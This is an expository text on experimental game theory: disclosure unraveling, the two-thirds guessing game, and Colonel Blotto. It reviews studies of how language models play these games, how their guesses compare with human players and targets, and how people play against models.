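Elimination also underlies a well-known argument about private information. When insurers began offering discounts to drivers who let a device track their driving, the economist George Akerlof expected careful drivers to accept first. The remaining drivers would then look riskier as a group and pay more, giving the next most careful drivers a reason to accept, and so on until hardly anyone could afford to refuse.

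Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) tested this argument in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* with groups of six people playing workers. Their productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and everyone knew this list. Each worker could reveal her productivity and earn that amount minus a fee, or conceal it and earn the average productivity of everyone who concealed. In the only equilibrium, everyone except the least productive worker reveals.

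Strict dominance is enough to reach this equilibrium, so the theorem on common belief in rationality applies directly. Suppose the fee is 100. The worker with 200 should always conceal, because revealing would earn her only 100 and concealing never earns her less than 200. Once the others know this, the worker with 607 can earn at most 490 by concealing, whatever the rest do, so she should reveal and earn 507. Revealing becomes the better choice for the worker with 582 only after that, and the argument continues down the list one worker at a time, taking six rounds in total. With a fee of 28, it takes only three rounds, because the second settles the choices of the top three workers at once and the third settles those of the next two.

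Benndorf and colleagues used both fees and two ways of deciding. In the simultaneous version, players had five minutes to choose without seeing the others' choices. In the other version, they saw everyone's current choice and what they would earn from revealing or concealing. They could switch as often as they liked, and only the final choices counted. A last-moment switch extended the time by ten seconds. Players in this version could compare the two amounts and did not have to predict what anyone else would do.

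| | Fee 100, simultaneous | Fee 28, simultaneous | Fee 100, choices visible | Fee 28, choices visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Top five workers who revealed | 55% | 78% | 67% | 95% |
| Revealed with productivity 607 | 73% | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| Revealed with productivity 448 | 0% | 60% | 42% | 91% |
| Groups that reached equilibrium | 0% | 30% | 42% | 73% |

Workers further down the list were less likely to reveal when the argument was long and they had to work it out for themselves. With the higher fee and simultaneous choices, none of the eleven workers with a productivity of 448 revealed. Each would have needed to trust the four workers above her to reveal.

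The lower fee had a clear effect, but the evidence on visible choices is weaker. At the higher fee, the rise from 55 to 67 per cent could easily be due to chance. Seeing the others' choices does not help much if one person can stop the process. Suppose the fee is 100 and the worker with 607 conceals, perhaps because she has not understood the game. If everyone else is also concealing, they all earn 483. The worker with 582 would get only 482 by revealing, and those below her would lose more. With a fee of 28, she and the worker with 551 would still gain by revealing, so the process could continue without the first worker.

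A group also reaches equilibrium only if every worker takes the steps of reasoning their role requires. In an earlier study of a similar game, Benndorf and colleagues found that 82 per cent of people took at least one step, 45 per cent at least three and only 7 per cent at least five. If these people fill the roles at random and naive players conceal, the chance that all five top workers take the steps they need is 0.4 per cent with the higher fee and simultaneous choices, and 27 per cent with the lower fee. The observed shares were 0 and 30 per cent.

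When choices were visible, the process often followed the theoretical order. With the higher fee, exactly one worker had a reason to start revealing at each stage as the group moved down the list. That worker was always the most likely to switch, accounting for 53 to 61 per cent of the responses. People can therefore carry out elimination step by step when they only have to respond to the previous step.

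### When elimination predicts well

Elimination can predict play poorly even when it takes few rounds. Most players in the two-player game do not choose zero, although one round of elimination leads to it, and Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's players started far from an equilibrium that took only three rounds to reach. The number of rounds matters more when each round depends on a different person, as in the disclosure game. In that game, elimination predicted almost every choice once players could see what they would earn and no single mistake could stop the process.

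When people have to anticipate one another, whether they respond in the same direction as others or the opposite one matters more than the number of rounds of elimination. Elimination predicts first choices poorly when choices are complements and the obvious starting point is far from equilibrium. The ordinary two-thirds game has both features, and its multiplier is large enough for rational players to magnify a naive minority's error considerably. With substitutes and at least five or six players, guesses are much closer to the number that elimination predicts.

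Players may reach the equilibrium without eliminating dominated strategies, just as they may guess low in the ordinary game without doing so. In the substitutes game, they can come close to 60 because they expect other people's errors to cancel out.

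## Language models as players

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers can describe the two-thirds game to a model and ask it for a number. They can repeat the question a hundred times in separate sessions, each with no memory of the earlier ones, then change a single phrase about the opponents and ask again, which they can't do with people. But the text that models learn from almost certainly includes explanations of this game and reports of what people chose, so a model may give a clever answer without working anything out. Models also change quickly, so a result about one may not hold for its successor.

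### Sixteen classic experiments with five models

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, replaced human players with language models in 16 situations from five earlier studies, including Nagel's. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. Each model gave 50 answers in each situation.

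The prompt gave the number of players and the multiplier, and described the opponents, for example as undergraduates from various faculties. It then described the model as a member of the same group, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. The model had to choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt mentioned no prize, and the models got no feedback.

In Nagel's setting with a multiplier of two thirds, the five models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, compared with an average of 36.7 for her students. The models also guessed lower than her students when the multiplier was one half. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models play in a more sophisticated way than people and tend to see their competitors as "more sophisticated agents than human players do".

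### Comparing the guesses with the target

A model that guesses lower than people may still guess badly, because a guess can be too low. Alekseenko and colleagues compare the models with the human averages, but the prize depends on how close a guess is to the target. In four of the situations, with 18 players each, the published human average is enough to calculate the target. The table gives each model's average guess, with its distance from the calculated target in brackets.

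| Opponents and multiplier | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 (−0.8) | 20.4 (+6.9) | 19.6 (+6.1) | 9.2 (−4.4) | 2.0 (−11.5) |
| Nagel's students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 (−8.3) | 22.0 (−2.5) | 22.2 (−2.2) | 14.9 (−9.6) | 2.8 (−21.7) |
| Grosskopf and Nagel's students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 (+1.0) | 26.1 (+6.6) | 23.7 (+4.2) | 23.3 (+3.8) | 15.9 (−3.6) |
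| Grosskopf and Nagel's professionals, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 (+2.7) | 20.5 (+7.9) | 21.6 (+8.9) | 7.4 (−5.3) | 0.7 (−11.9) |

Llama 4 Maverick was the worst player of the five models, although its guesses were the closest to zero and so look the most sophisticated by that measure. Its average guesses missed the four targets by about 12 points, slightly more than the human averages did. Claude Sonnet 4 missed by about 3 points and the other three models by 5 or 6.

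Llama played as if people were more sophisticated than they were. Its guess of 2.8 makes sense only if the others average about 4, but Nagel's students averaged 37. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed too low against three of the four groups. The two OpenAI models guessed too high against three of the four, so they more often played as if people were less sophisticated than they were. Claude's guesses were close to the target or slightly above it, except against Nagel's students with a multiplier of two thirds.

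Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human average but only 11 are below the target. The lower guesses may well mean that the models rate people more highly than people rate each other, but many people guess high because they have not worked out the game, whatever they think of their opponents. The stronger claim that models overrate people fits Llama and, less consistently, Gemini.

The models also misjudged how the two groups of students differed. Grosskopf and Nagel's first-year students guessed lower than Nagel's students, and the target was 5 points lower, but all five models guessed higher against them, as if the first-years were more naive. GPT-4o's average guess fell by less than 2 points when the multiplier dropped from two thirds to one half, while the target fell by 11.

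These targets are approximate. Only 36 first-years played in groups of 18, so their average could easily be a few points off. Allowing for the model's own guess would lower each target by less than half a point. Even a model whose average guess is on target may rarely win if its individual guesses vary widely.

### Two players

With two players, a player who chooses zero can never lose, so a model does not need to judge its opponent. None of the five models reliably chose zero. Their average choices ranged from 18.7 to 26.0 against a first-year student and from 0.9 to 19.5 against someone from the audience of a decision-making conference.

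Llama guessed 0.9, but it averaged 18.7 when its opponent was described as a student. Zero is equally correct in both cases, so the low guess depended on the description of the opponent and doesn't show that Llama had solved the game.

GPT-4o mini wrote in one explanation that students with no training would probably average around 50, and that two thirds of that is about 33. Since many of them might think of this, it chose 22. This reasoning makes sense in a group of 18, but in a two-player game the lower number always wins. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o check all 500 explanations from the two-player games, and it found none containing the argument that zero is at least as good as any other guess whatever the opponent does.

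People make the same mistake, as Grosskopf and Nagel's students did when they treated a pair like a large group. So the failure does not distinguish these models from human players, although the models guessed lower.

### Clever, careless and angry opponents

The remaining situations show how much a brief description of the opponents can change a guess. In some, the prompt described the opponents as people with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In others, it described them as angry, or as neither angry nor sad. The table shows the models' average guesses.

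| Opponents | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers (24 players, *p* = 2/3) | 8.5 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low scorers (24 players, *p* = 2/3) | 27.9 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Neither angry nor sad (3 players, *p* = 0.7) | 9.8 | 23.4 | 29.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Angry (3 players, *p* = 0.7) | 25.4 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 5.3 | 10.1 |

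The models' guesses changed in the right direction, since real people with high scores guess lower than people with low scores, and angry people play less well than calm ones. The size of the changes is less realistic. Gemini and Llama guessed almost zero against ordinary calm people, but a group of untrained players is unlikely to average near zero on its first attempt.

The models may have guessed low partly because the prompt told each one that it shared its opponents' skills and intelligence. A player who expects everyone else to reason exactly as they do will arrive almost directly at zero. The prompt also makes the low guesses hard to interpret, since a model may have been responding to clever opponents or playing the part of a clever person. Agranov and colleagues avoided this problem because their undergraduates' own abilities stayed the same whoever they played against.

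*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses prompts that do not describe the model's own abilities and vary only in whether the opponents are humans or other AI models. The study concludes that models rank themselves as more rational than humans. However, its prompts call the game "Guess 2/3 of the Average" and tell the model to think step by step, so a model could easily draw on published explanations of the puzzle.

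### Why other studies found shallower play

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Lee and Kader (2024) tested six models available by the end of 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, had been trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each model made 100 guesses in an 11-player game and 100 more in each of several variations. Lee and Kader then estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. A typical value for people is 1.5.

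| Model | 11 players, *p* = 2/3 | 11 players, *p* = 1/2 | 11 players, *p* = 4/3 | 2 players, *p* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| o1-preview | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

Lee and Kader conclude that most of the models reason less deeply than people, but o1-preview reasons more deeply. In the standard game, though, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored above the typical human value. In the two-player version, o1-preview played almost as a fully rational player would, which none of the five models in the other study did.

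Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that language models played at levels between 0 and 1, lower than people in experiments. The study was circulating as a working paper in 2024, so the models it tested are probably no newer than that. Similarly, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 guessed 50 in a three-player game that Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) describe in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*.

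The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. With the same prompt, Lee and Kader's estimates ranged from 0 for GPT-3.5 to 4.4 for o1-preview. When they gave the models the other players' numbers, GPT-3.5 found a suitable guess in only 8 per cent of attempts, while the other five models answered correctly.

The prompts differed too. Lee and Kader told each model to act as a "human decision maker" and to give the responses it liked most, which encourages an ordinary human answer. Their prompt also included two worked examples, with winning numbers of 14 and 40, which could have influenced the guesses much as the example of 20 may have influenced *Financial Times* readers.

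The description of the opponents could explain a difference just as large. Lee and Kader did not describe the opponents as students or experts, whereas changing that description shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses by more than 24 points in Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment. No model appears in both studies, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from each cause. The claim that "language models reason at level 1" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the model, the prompt and the opponents.

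### Larger models and narrower guesses

Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models of five sizes, measured by their number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. In Nagel's setting with a multiplier of two thirds, the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters guessed 53, 39 and 43 on average. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 34, and the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 18.

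Alekseenko and colleagues treat model size as a rough measure of sophistication because the largest models came closest to equilibrium. But the target was 24.5, and the second-largest model guessed about 10 points too high and the largest about 7 too low. The pattern also reversed when the opponents were angry, with the smallest model averaging 26 and the largest 40.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested one older model family, Qwen 2.5, at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as size increased, but only after Teo excluded two of the sizes. The guesses of the other four would be in the expected order by chance one time in 24.

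The 3-billion model averaged 0.9 when Teo ran it in a heavily compressed form, which would count as about ten steps of best response. With lighter compression it averaged 44.5, and with even less compression, 39.2. The near-zero average was a side effect of storing the model's parameters less precisely, not a result of deeper reasoning.

The 32-billion-parameter model chose 44.44 almost every time. That is the highest guess left after two rounds of elimination, so the model may have started at 100, multiplied by two-thirds twice and stopped. Nagel's students did not seem to do this. The model's guess was 20 points above the target.

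Each model's guesses also fell at one or two points, while people's guesses spread across several. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, widened the spread around the same point but did not produce a mixture of players who reason to different depths. When Teo pooled models with different settings, the measure of spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Lee and Kader's results suggest similarly narrow play. Both ends of their 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's τ are 2.87, as would happen if nearly all of the model's 100 guesses were the same.

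A researcher who wants to know how a human group would behave cannot rely on asking one model a hundred times. Even if the model's average answer matched the group's, its answers would not include the choices of 67 or 100 that some people make, and those choices help set the target.

### Repeated play and fixed levels

Lee and Kader also had their models play ten periods with a multiplier of two thirds. After each period, the models learned the average, the target and whether they had won. GPT-3.5's guesses stayed near 50, and Claude Instant 1.2's fell only to about 22. The other four models' guesses were close to zero by the tenth period. When the multiplier was 4/3, only GPT-4, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 100.

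Lu likewise found that models approach the equilibrium over repeated periods, much as people do. The models converged faster in groups that mixed strategic types and when there was less uncertainty about how the others would play.

Teo, however, argues that models keep a fixed level of reasoning and do not revise their expectations as a game proceeds. The evidence comes from a different game, in which four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Each player does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do. People's contributions usually fall over the ten periods, by 0.91 tokens per period in the data Teo used. Contributions from Qwen models of every size stayed flat or rose, and announcing the last period did not make the 32-billion-parameter model contribute less at the end.

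The two sets of findings are compatible, because guesses in the two-thirds game can fall towards zero without deeper reasoning, as they did among Nagel's students. In the shared-fund game, a player who follows the others' last choices would copy their contributions and see no reason to lower her own.

### Models from 2026 against recorded players

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models using records of people playing the two-thirds game on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. The newest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, came out in July 2026. Each model saw the group's averages from earlier periods and chose a number, and the researchers checked whether that number would have won against the recorded players.

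In a separate task, they asked the models for a first guess without any history and compared these guesses with people's first guesses. The distance in the table is the average number of points each guess in one set would have to move for the two sets to match.

| Model | Sessions won | Distance from people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 25.1 |
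| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 35.5 |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT | 2% | 10.2 |

Huang and colleagues treat 17 per cent as a sign that the task is still hard, but how good that score is depends on group size. The average player wins 20 per cent of the time in a group of five and 10 per cent in a group of ten, so 17 per cent could be below average or well above it.

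GPT-4.1, from April 2025, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, which came out almost a year later and did much better on economics contest problems. The models' distances from people's guesses suggest a reason. If a model always guesses zero, this distance equals the average of people's guesses, and 35.5 would be a typical average for students. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both have a distance of exactly 35.5, so they probably guessed zero or very close to it, although very high guesses could produce the same figure. A first guess of zero would miss a target of about 24, as it did for the newspaper readers who had found the equilibrium.

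Socrates, in the last row, had the opposite problem. This small model, which other researchers had trained on social-science surveys, came closest of all 20 models to people's first guesses but won only 2 per cent of its sessions, because a player who guesses like the crowd will usually be well above the target.

A model that guesses poorly may still know how people choose. Huang and colleagues also asked the models to describe how a whole population would choose in nine economic games. GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 24.9 when the researchers asked it for individual moves. Most general-purpose models likewise described human choices better than they reproduced them. To win, a model must also work out the best response to the choices it describes.

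### Reasoning or recall

A model that guesses 0 or 22 may have worked through the game or reproduced the known answer to a famous puzzle. In one transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model writes that the game resembles the "two-thirds of average" puzzle, considers a few small numbers and chooses 0. In a later period, it justifies 0 as the only stable equilibrium. But this version had two players and paid them according to how close they came to the target, so the best guess was half of the opponent's likely choice. The model recognised the puzzle and gave its standard solution instead of predicting what its opponent would choose.

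Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models generally retrieve the theoretical solutions to well-known games from text, whereas people fall short of them because their capacity to calculate is limited. The theory predicts that models will match the solution in famous games. This is hard to test here because Teo allows either the equilibrium or a level-k prediction to serve as the solution, and the literature on this game contains both. A model could have learned the level-k predictions of 33 and 22 from its training text as easily as the equilibrium of zero.

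Changing the multiplier gives some evidence that the models rely on recall. In Lee and Kader's experiment, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview all scored lower with a multiplier of one half than with the more familiar two thirds, while Nagel's students reasoned about equally far with both. With 4/3, nearly all the models seemed to guess at random, although five of the six could find the best response when they knew the others' numbers. Lee and Kader suggest that the models had learned from versions in which the numbers go down. But they note that Ho, Camerer and Weigelt estimated zero steps for human players with a multiplier of 1.3, so the difficulty may lie partly in the game or the estimation method.

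Alekseenko and colleagues disguised the game. In one version, contestants on a television show put between 0 and 100 stones into a pot. The order of the models stayed much the same, but some guesses changed a great deal. In the two-player game against a student, Llama's average guess fell from 18.7 to 0.9. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in Nagel's two-thirds setting, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22 to 34. These changes are evidence against careful reasoning, because the best guess was still the same. The stable results could still reflect recall, since the arithmetic had not changed and a model could recognise the puzzle.

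### Games built to measure up to ten steps

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) offers a better test of depth of reasoning, using four new games in which each depth up to nine or ten steps leads to a different choice. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

In one of the games, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player also earns a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for exactly one less. A naive player asks for 70. The best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and the tenth such response is 50.

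A model could continue that series by subtracting two each time without reasoning about the other player. In another game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. They earn bonuses for choosing a number exactly 3 below one neighbour's or exactly 7 above the other's. The best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so repeatedly subtracting the same number does not produce the series. The other two games adapt an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a bargaining game in which two players claim shares of a fixed total.

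The researchers either described to the models how deeply their opponent reasoned or showed them 30 of its past choices. The table gives the range of correct answers across the four models, with past choices that contained relatively few random errors.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Past choices shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
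| Bargaining | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when the researchers described the opponent's depth, but it was within one step of the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time. When the answer required more than four steps, it usually stopped one step short. It worked out each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps.

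These results are good evidence that models from 2026 can follow a long chain of best responses in a game they cannot have memorised. They do not show that any particular low guess in the two-thirds game came from such a chain. A player in that game also has to decide how many steps the others will take, and the models were much less reliable when they had to infer this from behaviour. They were right more often when their written reasoning included what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning included this in only 6 per cent of cases, but the model was right in 40 per cent of those and 19 per cent of the rest.

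Some of the clearest errors came against naive opponents. The models correctly predicted what such an opponent would do from its past choices. They should then have best-responded once to that prediction, but they continued for several more steps.

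## People playing against language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes report what they call the first controlled laboratory experiment, with money at stake, on people playing the two-thirds game against language models. The students in the experiment guessed lower against models than against other people. Several chose zero because they expected the models to choose it too, although both models had guessed 50.

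### The same students against people and against models

In April 2024, 72 students played in groups of three for a prize of £3. Most studied quantitative subjects, but none were from the economics department. They chose whole numbers, and the multiplier was the usual two thirds.

Each student first played this game and five variations of it against others in the room. They next predicted some of the other students' guesses, and then played once against ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers had put the same question to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier and used those answers to calculate the students' winnings. Nobody saw any results until the end.

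| | Against two students | Against two models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Guessed zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average guess, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The drop of 6 points is about as large as the one Agranov and colleagues saw when undergraduates faced PhD students instead of one another. Players chose zero 11 times against the models and 3 times against people, and Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute most of the 6-point drop to this difference. But by the averages in the table, the zeros account for about half of it.

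Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, but more than a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. Some of those who guessed higher may have thought the models were less sophisticated than students, and others may just have picked a slightly different number the second time.

### The students who could find zero

Barak and Costa-Gomes also wanted to know whether strong reasoners treated the models differently from everyone else. They counted a student as a strong reasoner if she met three conditions:

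- She guessed zero in at least one of two two-player games, where zero can never lose.
- She picked a winning number in a nine-player game when she could see the other eight guesses.
- In the two-player game with a multiplier of two thirds, she guessed no higher than the lowest guess she predicted from the other students.

Sixteen students met the first condition, and all of them also met the second. Twelve, or 16.7 per cent of the sample, met all three. The third condition is less demanding than it looks, because anyone who guesses zero meets it automatically. The 12 strong reasoners are the same 12 students who guessed zero in the two-player game with a multiplier of two thirds.

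The strong reasoners were more likely than the other students to guess zero against the models, but the paper gives inconsistent counts. One passage implies that 4 of the 11 zeros came from strong reasoners, and another puts the number at 6. So either a third or a half of the 12 strong reasoners guessed zero, compared with about a tenth of the other students. The paper's statistical test gives a 7 per cent probability of a difference this large arising by chance, but the test is based on 17 strong reasoners instead of 12.

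On either count, at least half of the strong reasoners guessed above zero against the models. They had guessed zero in the two-player game, where it cannot lose, so they probably doubted that the models would choose it. At least five of the students who guessed zero against the models had not guessed it in the two-player game. They may have worked it out later, or thought of zero as the sort of answer a clever machine would give.

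### Reasoning and cooperation as reasons for zero

After the game against the models, the researchers asked the students to explain their guesses. Six of the 11 who had chosen zero cited the models' ability to reason their way to that answer, saying, for example, that the models would work through the steps or know similar problems. A student who expects both models to guess zero should also guess zero.

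Four others said they expected the models to cooperate. They thought the models would choose zero so that everyone could share the prize.

Cooperation is an odd reason because the prize is £3 whatever the players do, so they have nothing to gain as a group by cooperating. If all three guess the same number, each receives £1, which is also what equally skilled players would win on average by competing. A cautious person might prefer a certain £1 to a one-in-three chance of £3, but it is hard to see why a chatbot would.

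A wish to share the prize also doesn't explain why the four students chose zero in particular, because three guesses of 25 would split it just as well. Unlike 25, zero is the equilibrium, and Barak and Costa-Gomes infer that the students had recognised this. That seems plausible, since the researchers count three of the four as strong reasoners, but zero is also an obvious number for people to agree on.

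### What the mistaken belief cost

The models' explanations show little of the reasoning that students credited them with. Claude reasoned that 100 would probably be too high and zero might be too low, so it settled on 50 as a balance. ChatGPT confused the game with the centipede game and recommended a number near the middle because it would probably be close to the average, without taking the multiplier into account.

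The students who guessed zero were therefore wrong about the models, but they still won. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, so zero is 22.2 away from the target and 50 is 27.8 away. Every other guess below 50 would also have won the full £3, so a student who lowered her guess from 29 to 23 gained nothing. A guess of 50 would have won a third of the prize, and any higher guess would have won nothing.

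In a larger group, a student with the same belief would have lost. The table shows the result for a student who guesses zero when all her opponents are models that guess 50.

| Players, including the student | Target | Zero misses by | 50 misses by | Result for zero | Lowest guess that wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 | Wins | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Shares the prize | 1 |
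| 5 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 | Loses | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | Loses | 12 |
| 18 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 18.5 | Loses | 15 |

As the group grows, the student's guess of zero lowers the average less, and the target moves closer to 33.3. With five or more players, she loses if she assumes the models reason perfectly, but would win by assuming they are naive and guessing 33.

Even with three players, zero was safe only because the two models gave similar answers. If the student guesses zero and her opponents guess *a* and *b*, where *a* is the lower number, the target is 2(*a* + *b*)/9. She wins if the target is less than half of *a*, which means *b* must be less than 1.25 times *a*. Against guesses of 30 and 50, for instance, the target is 17.8, and the player who guessed 30 wins. The guesses of two students picked at random will often differ by more than a quarter, so zero is much riskier against people.

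Zero can therefore never lose against two models that always guess the same number, however badly they reason. One student came close to this argument by saying that the models would cooperate at least with each other. But if cooperating meant working as a team, the models should guess different numbers. One could guess 100 to raise the target and the other 29. If the student guessed zero, the target would be about 28.7, and the model that guessed 29 would win.

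Newer models often guess far below 50, so zero can be either the only good choice or a bad one. If both models guess zero, the student must also guess zero to get a share. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o averaged close to 3 and 22 when Alekseenko and colleagues described the models' opponents as Nagel's students. If the two models guess 3 and 22, zero loses to 3, while a guess of 5 wins. A general belief that models are rational is therefore not enough for the student to choose a good guess.

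### How firm the difference is

All the students played against people before they played against models, so practice could explain part of the drop. Guesses also fell without feedback in Weber's experiment. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students had also just predicted one another's guesses, which may have made them think further about the game.

The four sessions allow a partial check of the effect of practice. In three of them, the three-player game against people came in the fourth or fifth round, after students had had some practice. In the other session, with 18 students, it came first. Without that session, the average difference between the two kinds of opponent falls from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The difference within the omitted session must have been about 12 points, as we would expect if practice lowers guesses.

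Dropping a quarter of the students also makes any real effect harder to detect. The increase in zeros is somewhat more robust. In the three remaining sessions, 16.7 per cent of students guessed zero against models and 5.6 per cent against people (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that more people choose zero against models, but weak evidence about how far the average guess falls. If half the students had faced the models first, the researchers could have separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of practice.

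The instructions may also have contributed. They described the opponents as "advanced language models" and later as "advanced generative artificial intelligence chatbots", but did not describe the other students' abilities. A student with no opinion about ChatGPT could have taken the word "advanced" as a hint to guess low.

This experiment from April 2024 is also out of date, because people in 2026 have far more experience with chatbots and the chatbots play differently. It was still the entry for people playing the guessing game against models in Teo's May 2026 review of 15 comparisons of people and models. Later experiments with newer models use other games.

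### Beliefs about machines in bargaining games

When asked directly, people also say they expect machines to be rational. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) asked 100 people to rate how a decision-maker chooses, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.4 among those who rated AI and 4.3 among those who rated a typical person.

In the study, 626 people then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Everyone received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. Among those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who thought it came from a person.

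The study's explanation is that people become more rational because they think their opponent is rational. However, accepting pays 10 cents more than refusing regardless of who made the offer, so a belief about the proposer's reasoning gives no financial reason to change one's answer. People may instead feel less need to punish a machine for being unfair, which the study does not rule out. Participants also rated the proposer's reasoning after deciding, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit their decision.

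In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with either another person or an AI agent based on an OpenAI GPT model. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and the points lost value with each refusal. People offered less to the AI than to other people. But unlike the participants in the ultimatum game, they were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person. They were more willing to accept one from the AI when its earnings could go to another participant.

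Concerns about fairness make both experiments harder to interpret. The guessing game is a cleaner test of what people think about a machine's reasoning because players don't make or refuse offers.

### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

In late 2025, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran a set of tournaments in which people hardly changed their strategy when playing against language models (*Not Yet*, 2026). The game was a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide limited resources among several contests. Each player was a candidate who distributed 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate with more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

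About 200 people entered three tournaments, in which every entry played every other entry. The first had entries only from people. The second added one entry from each of several popular models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from models. The table counts a state as strong if it received more than 11 trips, which is roughly an equal share. The last column gives the estimated advantage of a plan with five strong states over a plan with one.

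| Tournament | People with five strong states | Extra points for five strong states |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 54.6% | 34 |
| People and a few models | 50.2% | 41 |
| Equal numbers of people and models | 48.3% | 44 |

Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treat models much like human competitors. A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column, is that people had little reason to change. Plans with five strong states were the most successful type in all three tournaments, and one such entry won the first two and came fourth in the third.

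The design also made it easy to repeat an entry. People submitted all three plans on the same form, in the same order, without seeing any results in between. The prizes were signed popular-science books and a lunch with the researchers, and many people may not have thought these worth the effort of working out a new plan.

A player who thinks her opponents are more rational has a clear reason to guess lower in the two-thirds game. In Colonel Blotto, believing that models are clever does not tell her which states to visit. No single plan is an equilibrium in that game, because an opponent who foresees a plan can choose another that beats it. People could therefore hold the same opinion of models in both games and act on it only in the guessing game.

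The models differed too much for a single opinion of them to be useful to players. People took the top ten places in every tournament, and models did worse on average. But in the third tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 averaged between 277 and 294 points, compared with 206.5 for all entries. The weakest models averaged about 70.
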